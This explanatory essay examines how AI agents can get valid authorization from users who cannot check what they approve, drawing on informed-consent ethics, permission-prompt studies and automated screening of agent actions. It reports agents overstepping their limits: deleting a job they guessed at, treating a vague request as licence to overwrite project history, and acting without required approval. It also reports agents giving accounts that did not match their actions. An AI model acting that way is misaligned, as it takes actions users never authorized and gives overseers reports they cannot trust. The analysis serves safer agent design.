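# How AI agents should get meaningful authorization from users who cannot check what they sign

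## What authorization is, and what a user may be unable to check

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software. A chatbot can recommend a train, but an agent can buy the ticket, and it can just as easily take out a loan, share a phone number or accept a page of contract terms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty specialists in Valencia, describes systems that plan, coordinate and execute ever longer chains of work with less human oversight.

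Authorization is a user's decision to let an agent take a particular action, or a defined range of actions, on the user's behalf. Agents usually seek it through an approval prompt, a message that asks the user to allow or deny an action before the agent proceeds. Prompts matter most before consequential actions, meaning those that cost money, bind the user legally, disclose private data or are hard to undo. Tapping "Allow" lets the agent go ahead, but it is weak evidence that the user knew what would happen next. For users who read little, speak another language or lack specialist knowledge, it may be no evidence at all.

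In a hypothetical example, a market trader with little schooling asks the voice assistant on her phone for a loan of 10,000 in local currency. The assistant finds two offers.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | 9,700, after a fee | 10,000, after two days |
| Takes back over 12 weeks | 12,400 | 11,000 |
| Cost to the trader | 2,700 | 1,000 |
| Access to the phone's contacts | Yes | No |
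| Commission to the assistant's maker | Yes | No |

Lender A also collects by automatic debit. Lender B's loan does not involve the trader's contacts, and it is the better loan unless a two-day wait would cost her more than the difference of 1,700. If the assistant describes Lender A's loan and she says yes, has she authorized it?

### The conditions of valid consent

Medicine has the most developed theory of such permissions, because doctors and researchers have spent decades asking for them from people who know far less than they do. The theory also applies outside medicine. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), O'Neill counts buying a train ticket and borrowing a library book among the transactions that are acceptable only if everyone takes part willingly and knows how the others' actions will affect them.

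In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden and Beauchamp define informed consent by four conditions: the person substantially understands, is substantially free of control by others, authorizes someone to do a particular thing, and does so intentionally. The usual account instead lists five elements: disclosure of the relevant facts, understanding of them, voluntariness, competence (the capacity to decide) and the consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp think this list describes the habits of hospitals and courts better than it defines consent. For example, a physician about to undergo a procedure she knows well can give informed consent even if nobody discloses anything to her.

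The fourth condition distinguishes authorizing from complying. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who submits to a doctor's orders with a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal, yielding without giving permission. To authorize, a person uses whatever right or control she has to give someone else the right to act, and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. She must also understand that she is doing this. Her authorization may be narrow, covering one carefully described procedure, or broad, covering actions within general guidelines. Agents need both kinds, because approving every click would take a user about as much work as doing the task herself.

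Faden and Beauchamp set this apart from a second sense of the term, "effective" consent, which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. The two can come apart. In their example a well-informed nineteen-year-old decides, after long discussion, to give a kidney to her twin, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has autonomously authorized the operation, and her consent is ineffective. Approval prompts invite the opposite failure. The software treats every tap on "Allow" as permission, so the consent is always effective in this procedural sense, even when the user could not read the message. (What the law makes of her signature is a separate matter.)

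### How much the person must understand

Studies have repeatedly found that competent adults who joined clinical trials misunderstood basic facts about the trials. Dougherty explains in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) that if patients must understand what doctors disclose, malpractice is widespread, and that insisting on understanding would shut off valuable treatment and research if no feasible reform would bring patients to understand.

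One response is to keep requiring understanding. Faden and Beauchamp require the person to understand the facts she would consider material to her decision, wherever she learned them. Under American law, consent depends mainly on what the doctor disclosed. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that the law should also require patients to understand what they consent to, because otherwise consent is a mere formality.

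Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, defends consent without comprehension. He argues that the usual standard, which requires comprehension, treats an ethical aspiration as a minimum requirement, makes the researcher solely responsible for meeting it, and would force many otherwise ethical studies to close. His defense relies on independent reviewers to protect participants. If they have found that a trial's direct benefits to the participant outweigh its risks, joining is already in her clinical interest, even if she misunderstands the odds.

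Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that hardly any trials are like this. Research needs blood draws, scans and biopsies that the patient's treatment does not, and these add risk without benefiting her. Bromwich also rejects Sreenivasan's suggestion that an ignorant yes should be treated the same as an ignorant no, because someone who agrees in ignorance gives up a protection, while someone who refuses may miss a benefit but has not been trespassed on. Both replies apply fairly well to agents. No independent reviewer has certified that Lender A's loan is good for the trader. If she mistakenly says no, she loses a loan she can ask for again, but if she mistakenly says yes, she hands over money and contacts. An agent that cannot tell whether she has understood should therefore treat her answer as a no.

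Sreenivasan makes a different argument in a later talk, which the University of Oxford published as *Waiver or Understanding*. Patients may waive some of the information due to them and still enroll in a trial. A dying patient who has settled on a last-chance trial might not want to hear the risk figures, for fear that they will scare her out of it. If she has a right to skip that information, understanding it cannot be a condition of valid consent. This argument applies to agents because people often hire help so that they don't have to study the details. But Sreenivasan is willing to grant that the choice to waive may itself require some understanding. A trader who says "just pick one" has waived little if she does not know that the assistant's maker earns a commission on one of the picks.

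Much of the disagreement comes from treating disclosure and understanding as one requirement. In *Informed Consent* (2021), Millum and Bromwich use two cases to separate what the person asking must disclose from what the person answering must understand. In the first, a researcher knows that a drug has risks A and B, tells the participant about both, and adds that there may be others. In the second, she says the same thing but also knows of risk C. The participant understands the same facts in both cases, yet his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. The difference must lie in what the researcher did, which was to control his decision by withholding C.

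On this account, disclosure exists to prevent that kind of control. The person asking must tell the person deciding a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to his decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also put it in a form he can follow. If she explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish, she controls what he learns just as much as if she had stayed silent. The same is true if she uses jargon she could predict he wouldn't understand.

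The understanding requirement is much smaller. The person must know that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. Millum and Bromwich define the last item in an earlier paper, *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), as understanding how the rights between the two parties will change. A patient who validly consents to a blood draw must understand that he is permitting someone to put a needle in his arm and take a little blood, but he need not know the risks or the purpose.

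This test is lenient in medicine but may be stricter for loans, because the terms of a loan largely are the change in rights, while the risks of a blood draw are separate from the act of drawing blood. If the trader says yes to Lender A, she owes 12,400, and the lender may debit her account and read her contacts. By Millum and Bromwich's test, she has to understand all of that. The existence of Lender B and the commission fall under disclosure, because the assistant's maker knows both facts, both are relevant, and the trader would expect to hear them. Millum and Bromwich wrote about clinical research, so this extends their argument, but the extension seems natural.

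O'Neill also argues that a person who consents to a description does not consent to everything that follows from it. At Alder Hey hospital in England, some parents had agreed to the removal of "tissue" from their children and objected when they learned that it had included organs. Organs consist of tissue, but in O'Neill's view the parents were still right. Similarly, a user who agrees to "connect your phone to the lender" has not agreed to have every contact read, unless the user understands that connecting the phone includes this.

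Listing every implication would overwhelm the user, however, and Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, deny that more specific consent is always better. They treat consent as an act of communication by which a person sets aside particular rights, so it has to be understood. O'Neill's practical advice is to give the person a small amount of accurate information, with easy ways to get more and to withdraw consent. An agent can readily provide more information because it can keep answering questions. Withdrawal is harder to offer for the actions that matter most, since withdrawing consent cannot undo a lender's copying of a contact list.

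The minimal view is harder to accept when people understand almost nothing of what they hear. Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that involves implanting a device in his brain. He knows that surgeons will open his skull, so his consent may be valid, but enrolling him still looks wrong. Millum and Bromwich answer that the doctor has a further duty to help Billy decide well, which grows with the stakes and sometimes requires testing his understanding.

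Dougherty thinks a person's consent can fail because she is in too poor a position to give it, even if the other party has offered every help it could. If that is right, an agent can explain patiently and in good faith and still fail to get valid authorization. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports that some recent writers think consent is still valid when a patient knows she understands poorly and prefers to go ahead anyway.

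Philosophers have not settled how much understanding authorization requires, but a designer need not wait for them. Everyone in the dispute accepts some minimum, and Millum and Bromwich's three items are a workable one for small, reversible actions. For consequential actions, the required understanding should rise toward Faden and Beauchamp's standard, because the duty to secure a good decision and Dougherty's worry about position both get stronger as the user has more to lose.

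People can lack even the first of the three items, knowing that there is something to consent to. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) argues that this is often true of patients in sub-Saharan Africa. The paper covers software that analyzes a patient's data and produces a result for someone to act on, with no mandatory human review in between. In Tanzania, tuberculosis programs use a system that reads chest X-rays where there is no radiologist. Brown and Yamoah write that nobody tells patients that software read the image, how often it errs or how to ask for a human check. They find that patients aren't told these things in eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia either. In Ghana, mobile operators offer chatbots that sort symptoms and advise people whether to seek care, and a user may have no way to tell from the screen that an AI system is making the judgment.

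Brown and Yamoah's case is conceptual and draws on validation studies and deployment guides. They point out that no one has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about these systems, so the number of patients who are unaware of them is unknown. The argument about consent does not depend on that number, because a patient who does not know that an agent is involved cannot authorize it, refuse it or ask for a person instead. Brown and Yamoah propose that clinics disclose the agent's role as part of consent, guarantee a route to human review and fit explanations to local conditions.

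### Four things a user may be unable to check

"The user doesn't understand" covers several different troubles, and a cure for one can be useless against another.

The user may be unable to read the text. The trader might understand every term if a neighbor explained it, yet get nothing from a screen of small print. She needs fewer and plainer words, spoken aloud or supported by pictures. A voice assistant can speak the words, but she still won't understand a contract written for lawyers. Millum and Bromwich observe that medical consent forms look like the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading, so the layout suggests that understanding doesn't matter. Approval prompts have the same problem.

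Language can be a separate obstacle, since simpler English doesn't help a user who reads only Spanish. That user needs a translation, with a check that the sums, dates and permissions match the original, because the user cannot compare the two versions. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) suggest in *Empowering Patient Autonomy* that language models could interpret for patients, answering their questions patiently and at any hour. In their design, a physician reviews the model's conversation with the patient and addresses any gaps before obtaining final consent.

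A user may also be unable to judge the merits of an offer. Someone can read every word of Lender A's offer in her own language and still have no idea whether 12,400 is a fair price for 9,700. Plainer wording won't help with that; she needs a comparison, or advice from someone who knows the market and gains nothing from her choice. Allen and colleagues argue that relying on others in this way doesn't make a decision any less one's own. House buyers don't usually rely on the estate agent alone; they ask relatives, look at listings and pay a lawyer. But Allen and colleagues also warn that a model that supports a decision can subtly manipulate it, and they cite a finding that people often rate their own understanding more highly when they believe that experts understand the matter and that they have access to those experts. An assistant that is always available could easily have the same effect.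 If its maker earns a commission from Lender A, the trader needs a second source of advice.

Last, the user may be unable to check whether the agent will do what it says. Financial education hardly helps, because a banker who understood both offers would hear the same sentence from the assistant as the trader does, and would know no more about which form it submitted. Jenkins and colleagues note that a human supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the event that mattered happened earlier, in a call to an outside service or in a subtask passed to another agent. They hold that oversight works only if the person responsible can find out what is going on, has the power and the authority to intervene, and has a procedure to follow when something goes wrong. A better explanation from the agent meets none of these conditions, because the user can't check whether the explanation is true.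 The surrounding software must instead take the lender, the amount and the permissions from the transaction itself, show them to the user, and block anything that differs from what she approved.

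## Choosing which actions to ask about, and when

In the example, the trader's assistant may take dozens of steps before she owes anyone money. It opens lenders' websites, reads their terms, fills in a form, connects her phone to the lender and submits the application. Asking her before every step would wear her out, but asking only once at the start would be too early, because no lender has been chosen yet. The designer has to decide which steps the assistant should ask about, when it should ask, and how it should handle the rest.

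### The actions that companies single out

OpenAI tells developers whose agents operate browsers and desktops to have the user confirm before the agent buys something, sends data, destroys anything or does something else that would be hard to undo. Typing sensitive details into a form counts as sending them, even before the agent presses "Submit", so an agent that follows this rule asks before it types the trader's identity number. Text on a web page never counts as permission.

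The reasoning goes back to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, published in early 2025 for an agent that used a browser. OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Searching for shoes is harmless, but buying the wrong pair is a nuisance, so the agent needed safeguards such as asking for explicit confirmation before completing a purchase. The policy also covered sending emails and deleting calendar events.

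OpenAI's short rule does not mention accepting contract terms, although no action matters more for someone borrowing money. Developers have to recognize for themselves that accepting terms is hard to reverse.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists more than twenty default rules for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. They block actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown outside code, or skip review and affect other people's work. These rules are about programming, but Anthropic's way of reading a request applies more widely. A request authorizes what it covers, and whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user approves it. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The rules block this because the user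 may have meant a different job. By the same reasoning, "get me a loan" does not authorize the agent to take a loan from Lender A.

### Who decides, and at what point

Agents use four main arrangements for deciding when to ask, often in combination. The user can approve each action as it comes up, or approve a plan before the work starts. She can also set rules in advance that allow a kind of action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask. Finally, a second model can screen the agent's actions and stop any that look dangerous.

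In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They granted each agent a small permission where they could, gave it tasks, changed the settings, and then tried to take the permission back. Four of the five relied on asking users to approve individual actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permission, and users could not approve actions in advance. They found no permission settings in its agent mode, which runs a remote browser, and it opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

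Some settings did not do what their labels suggested. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to revoke a session's permission to read or delete files in a folder. They conclude that commercial agents often make people choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer people can hardly see or control.

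Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from research papers. Five predict the user's policy from context and never ask her to state one. Only six clearly let her change or revoke a permission later, which is a serious gap because a user who did not understand a permission when she gave it may find out what it meant only afterward.

### What people catch when an agent asks

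After seeing many prompts, people start accepting them without reading them. This habituation carries over from one piece of software to another. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied a consent dialog for about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it. These users had sought out privacy software, so indifference to privacy is unlikely to explain the result.

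*Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly, so getting people to look at the permissions would have solved only part of the problem.

The best-known figure for agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier put it at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the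 real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. Habituation within the session can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but testers missed five commands in six before it had much time to set in. Perhaps they arrived with the habit, like Böhme and Köpsell's users, or perhaps many of them did not see why the command was dangerous. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, an OpenAI paper (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), attributes careless approvals to lack of expertise, tiredness or both. Fewer prompts can help a tired expert, but they do much less for someone who could not judge the first one.

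People who get too many prompts also find ways around them. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to let practically anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Plans and standing rules

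Users scrutinize plans more than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, against 3% of requests for single actions. Part of the gap must come from what users are being asked, because they may send back a safe plan just to improve it. But a plan is also easier to judge, since it describes the work in terms of what the user wants. The trader can say whether she wants a loan over twelve weeks, even if she can't say whether a particular call to a lender's server is safe.

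However, a plan leaves details open, and agents can depart from it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents. The most frequent error they found was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the activity list gave July 4 as the start date of a trip while the screen showed July 9. A user who has approved a plan to "find the cheapest loan and apply" should therefore still be asked about the loan itself.

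Rules set in advance should solve the problem of repetition, because the user decides once, before the agent is waiting for an answer. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, meaning things nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

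One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided on only the ten actions that a screening model passed to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
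|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the screening model, though that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The protection was weak mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This left most decisions until the agent was about to act, when people usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

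Yan can't say why people who had written rules approved more. One guess is that writing rules makes people feel already protected. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later and without random assignment, which weakens the comparison, but the result was similar in the original randomized sample. Some participants changed their minds. Before the task, they had said that the agent should never take certain actions, but when 56 of those actions came up under an "ask" rule, they approved 24.

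A "never" rule works if people are willing to use it. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the tasks required. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They could not know what would come up that day, and a blanket refusal can also block necessary actions, as "never" rules did 11 times across all four categories. People might find it easier to commit to narrower rules, such as "never share my contacts with a lender" or "never borrow more than 5,000". Such rules also suit a user who could not evaluate a contract, because she can base them on things she knows about.

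Permission by app is even broader. When Codex operates a computer, the user approves each app and can choose "Always allow", though OpenAI says Codex may ask again before sensitive or disruptive actions. A banking app both shows balances and sends money, so a user who always allows it depends on Codex to ask again before making a transfer.

Even the weakest group in Yan's study did much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, and more than a third of those actions were unwanted, which probably kept them alert. Real agents misbehave far less often, so a user who meets one bad action in a long run of good ones is more like Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants also all used English, and their prompts were easy to follow, so people who read little might do worse.

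### Letting a model screen the actions

Since people catch so few dangerous actions, software could check for them instead. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) checks Claude Code's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and performed just as well over long sessions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend the default to most Claude apps, so Michael and Roesner's walkthroughs describe an earlier situation.

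OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reviews only actions that would leave a restricted workspace. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which about 9,280 stay inside the workspace. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but the reviewer approves 713 and denies 7. Codex finds a safer alternative for 4 of the denied actions, so only 3 reach the user. In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which the agent had gone too far on its own initiative.

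Screening is least reliable when it is unclear what the user authorized. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of its classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. People who do not know a field are likely to make such vague requests. Both companies' evidence also comes from programming, where deleting a database is bad for nearly everyone. An expensive loan may hurt one trader and help another, so a screening model would need information about the trader's circumstances as well as the contract. OpenAI treats the two cases differently for now,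 and approvals for the apps that Codex operates still go to the user, according to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's guide to the feature.

The screening model's response to a suspicious action also matters. The one in Yan's experiment flagged all seven cases of overreach for participants to decide on, and they approved 46% of them. Even perfect detection gives little protection if the person deciding can't judge the flagged actions. Anthropic's classifier did better partly because it blocks suspicious actions first.

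Another kind of model predicts what the user would say. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues collected data-sharing decisions from 205 people and trained a model that predicted them with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% on its high-confidence predictions. This would save many prompts. But the researchers also found that participants often granted too much or too little, and a model trained on uninformed answers will repeat them faster than users would give them.

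If software can make an action reversible, it may not need to ask first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user commits them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The trader's assistant could similarly save a finished application as a draft overnight. This approach no longer works once the assistant discloses information or makes a payment.

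### When to stop during a long task

In long tasks, it matters when the agent asks the user to check its work, even if every step is harmless on its own. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time. A user who checks only at the end may have to undo all the work, but checking every step leaves her little reason to use an agent.

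Zhou and colleagues modeled this trade-off based on what their eight participants did. Participants first tried to confirm the result by comparing it with what they wanted. If it looked wrong, they diagnosed the error by checking the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. Then they corrected it by telling the agent what to change, and the agent redid the work from that point.

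The model puts a time on each stage. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. With equal times for every step (the full model lets them vary), the expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) · V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) · [D · (m − i) + K + R · (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

C is the time for one confirmation, D the time to inspect one step while looking for the error, K the time to explain the correction, and R the time the agent needs to redo one step. V is the shortest expected time for the work remaining after the last verified step. The user always spends C. If steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all correct, she carries on from *j*. If not, she has to find the first error, fix it and go on from there, and the sum adds up the time this takes for each possible position of the error, weighted by its probability. If the agent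 gets each step right with probability *p*, the first error falls at step *m* with probability p^(m − i − 1) · (1 − p).

An algorithm then works backward from the last step, which always gets a check, and finds the best place for the next check after each step. In Zhou and colleagues' five-step example, the agent's chances of getting the steps right are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5, so steps 4 and 5 run without a check between them.

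Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time with the schedule. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% longer.

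The result supports checking early whether the assistant has understood what the trader wants. It does not show when the assistant should ask about the contract, because the model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy. The model also assumes that a user who checks a result can tell whether it is right, but the study's first eight participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. In some of these trials, the agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and it was unclear whether that was an error.

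### The value of one prompt

A simple calculation can include the chance that the user misses the problem. Let *q* be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and B the benefit of a good one. If the agent acts without asking, the expected result is:

(1 − q) · B − q · L

Now suppose it asks. The user catches a wrong action with probability *d*, wrongly refuses a good one with probability *f*, and spends *c* in time and attention. The expected result becomes:

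(1 − q) · (1 − f) · B − q · (1 − d) · L − c

Subtracting the first from the second gives the value of the prompt:

d · q · L − f · (1 − q) · B − c

The first term is the loss the user prevents, the second is the benefit she loses by refusing good actions, and the third is the cost of asking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one action in fifty is wrong (q = 0.02), with L = 500, B = 20, c = 0.5 and f = 0.083. If the user catches 45% of wrong actions, the prompt is worth 4.5 − 1.6 − 0.5, or about 2.4. If she catches only 5%, the first term falls to 0.5 and the prompt is worth about −1.6, so she would be better off if the agent did not ask.

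The break-even point for these inputs is a catch rate of about 21%, higher than Anthropic's testers managed even early in a session. It depends heavily on the stakes, as the value of a prompt at three sizes of loss shows:

| Chance of catching a wrong action | Loss of 100 | Loss of 500 | Loss of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −1.2 | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers overall) | −1.9 | −0.8 | 11.5 |
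| 5% (the same testers after 50 prompts) | −2.0 | −1.6 | 2.9 |
| 0% | −2.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |

Small losses don't justify a prompt even for the best reviewer in the table, which supports letting software handle routine steps. When the possible loss is large, a prompt is justified even for a poor reviewer, as long as she catches some bad actions. The user in the bottom row cannot check at all. A prompt prevents no losses for her, but it still takes her attention and leads her to refuse some good actions, so it harms her however much she stands to lose. She needs a prompt she can use. The catch rate depends on how the screen presents the action, which is covered in the section on showing exactly what the agent will carry out.

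The formula compares asking with acting unasked, and both can be bad, so a negative value does not mean that the agent should act without asking. With a loss of 2,000, acting unasked has an expected result of about −20, and a prompt to someone who catches 5% barely changes that. In that case, the agent should wait until someone who can judge the action has reviewed it, or decline under the rules described in a later section.

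The formula also leaves out the effect that each prompt can have on the next, which may be less effective as a result. If a run of unnecessary questions lowers the catch rate from 17% to 5%, each later prompt about a possible loss of 500 is worth 1.2 less, a drop of more than twice the direct cost of asking. A designer who counts only the seconds spent on a prompt will therefore ask too often.

Nobody knows *q* and L exactly, either. The agent's own estimate is least reliable when it matters most, because an agent fooled by a malicious website will rate a wrong action as safe. The single sum also doesn't show who gains and who loses. On a bad loan, the trader bears the loss, while the assistant's maker may collect a commission.

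The formula also does not measure permission. The trader may have a right to decide who reads her contacts even if asking her prevents no loss, and dropping a useless prompt still leaves the agent without her consent. But keeping it is dangerous too, because it leaves a record of approval and makes her feel in control. Yan's participants reported high control under all three arrangements, including the one that protected them least.

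Finally, prompts and settings affect what people learn about their agents. Nama (2026), in *Agentic Literacy Debt*, argues that default settings teach users whether or not the designer intends it. Nama's concern is that if a single "Allow" button grants everything, the activity log is hidden, and the agent reports only after acting, people get used to granting access without scrutiny and never learn to supervise. Nama presents no data and exaggerates in claiming that every major platform offers one undifferentiated permission, since Michael and Roesner found separate settings for individual actions in Claude. But the concern has some merit for automatic screening. Someone who sees three questions in 10,000 actions may give each one full attention, or may have no idea what the agent has been doing. A readable record of what the screening model allowed and blocked would at least give them a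 chance to learn before the next question.

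## Explaining the action so that the user can follow it

When the assistant asks the trader about Lender A's loan, it has processed the whole contract, but it may have only a minute of her attention to explain it. Clinical trials offer useful evidence on how to do this, because researchers have often tested what participants took in from consent forms. Consent forms are much longer than approval prompts, so some of the findings need adjusting before an agent can use them.

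### What people take in from ordinary consent forms

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviews 14 studies that tested comprehension using questions with right and wrong answers. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pools results from 103 studies. Both reviews cover understanding of risks, the right to withdraw and randomization, in which chance decides which treatment a participant gets.

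| What participants should know | Lowest and highest result in the 14 studies | Pooled estimate from the 103 studies |
|---|---|---|
| They are free to withdraw | 63% to 100% | 75.8% |
| Risks and side effects | 7% to 100% | 67.0% |
| Randomization | 10% to 96% | 52.1% |

The 7% comes from a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, and the 100% from a group who could consult the form during the test. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of patients understand risks, randomization and placebos. The pooled figures are better, but Tam and colleagues found no improvement in thirty years, and only 54.9% of participants could name at least one risk. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 117 studies and found that only 39.4% of participants understood randomization.

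Averages also hide very poor results in particular places. In the Malian trial, 85% of urban participants understood that joining was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural participants. A designer who tests an explanation only on people in the capital could easily miss a failure of that size.

People also can't reliably tell how much they have understood. In an Argentine study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska include, 51.4% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% showed high knowledge when tested. So if the assistant asks the trader whether everything is clear, her yes is weak evidence that she understands.

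Patients may find randomization so hard to grasp because it contradicts what they expect. Doctors normally choose a treatment to suit the patient, but a randomized trial assigns it by chance. Similarly, the trader probably expects her assistant to be looking for the cheapest loan. She could easily miss a fact that contradicts this, such as the commission from Lender A, if the assistant mentions it only in passing.

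### Plain words, and enough of them

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average consent form requires an eleventh-grade reading level, while 54% of American adults read below a sixth-grade level. A text's reading grade level is the US school year needed to read it, as estimated from the length of its words and sentences.

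Emanuel and colleagues wrote two simpler versions of a 21-page form that a drug company had used in a trial of a stroke-prevention drug. For the 14-page version, they removed repetition, shortened sentences, put the risks in tables and drew timelines of the clinic visits. A health-literacy firm then replaced words such as "reimbursed" with phrases such as "getting paid back". The three-page version followed a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration drafted in 2024.

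The researchers randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the forms online. The readers imagined they were patients deciding whether to join, then answered 14 questions without being able to look back.

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading grade level | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
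| Could name the most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomization | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The short form was the easiest to read, but its readers did not score significantly better on average than readers of the long form. Emanuel and colleagues think that the medium form balanced brevity and detail, and the scores on individual questions support this. Readers of the medium form got 1.4 more answers right on average than readers of the short form. The two groups scored fairly close to each other on the most common risk and on randomization, so nearly all of the difference came from the other questions. Since the two forms used equally plain language, the most likely explanation is that the short form left out information readers needed. Its readers were also the most likely to want more information about the study's procedures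 (14.5%, compared with 2.9% for the long form).

The result is a reason not to treat brevity as the goal, though an approval prompt cannot run to 14 pages. A loan has far fewer material facts than a drug trial, so the assistant can usually state them all briefly in plain words.

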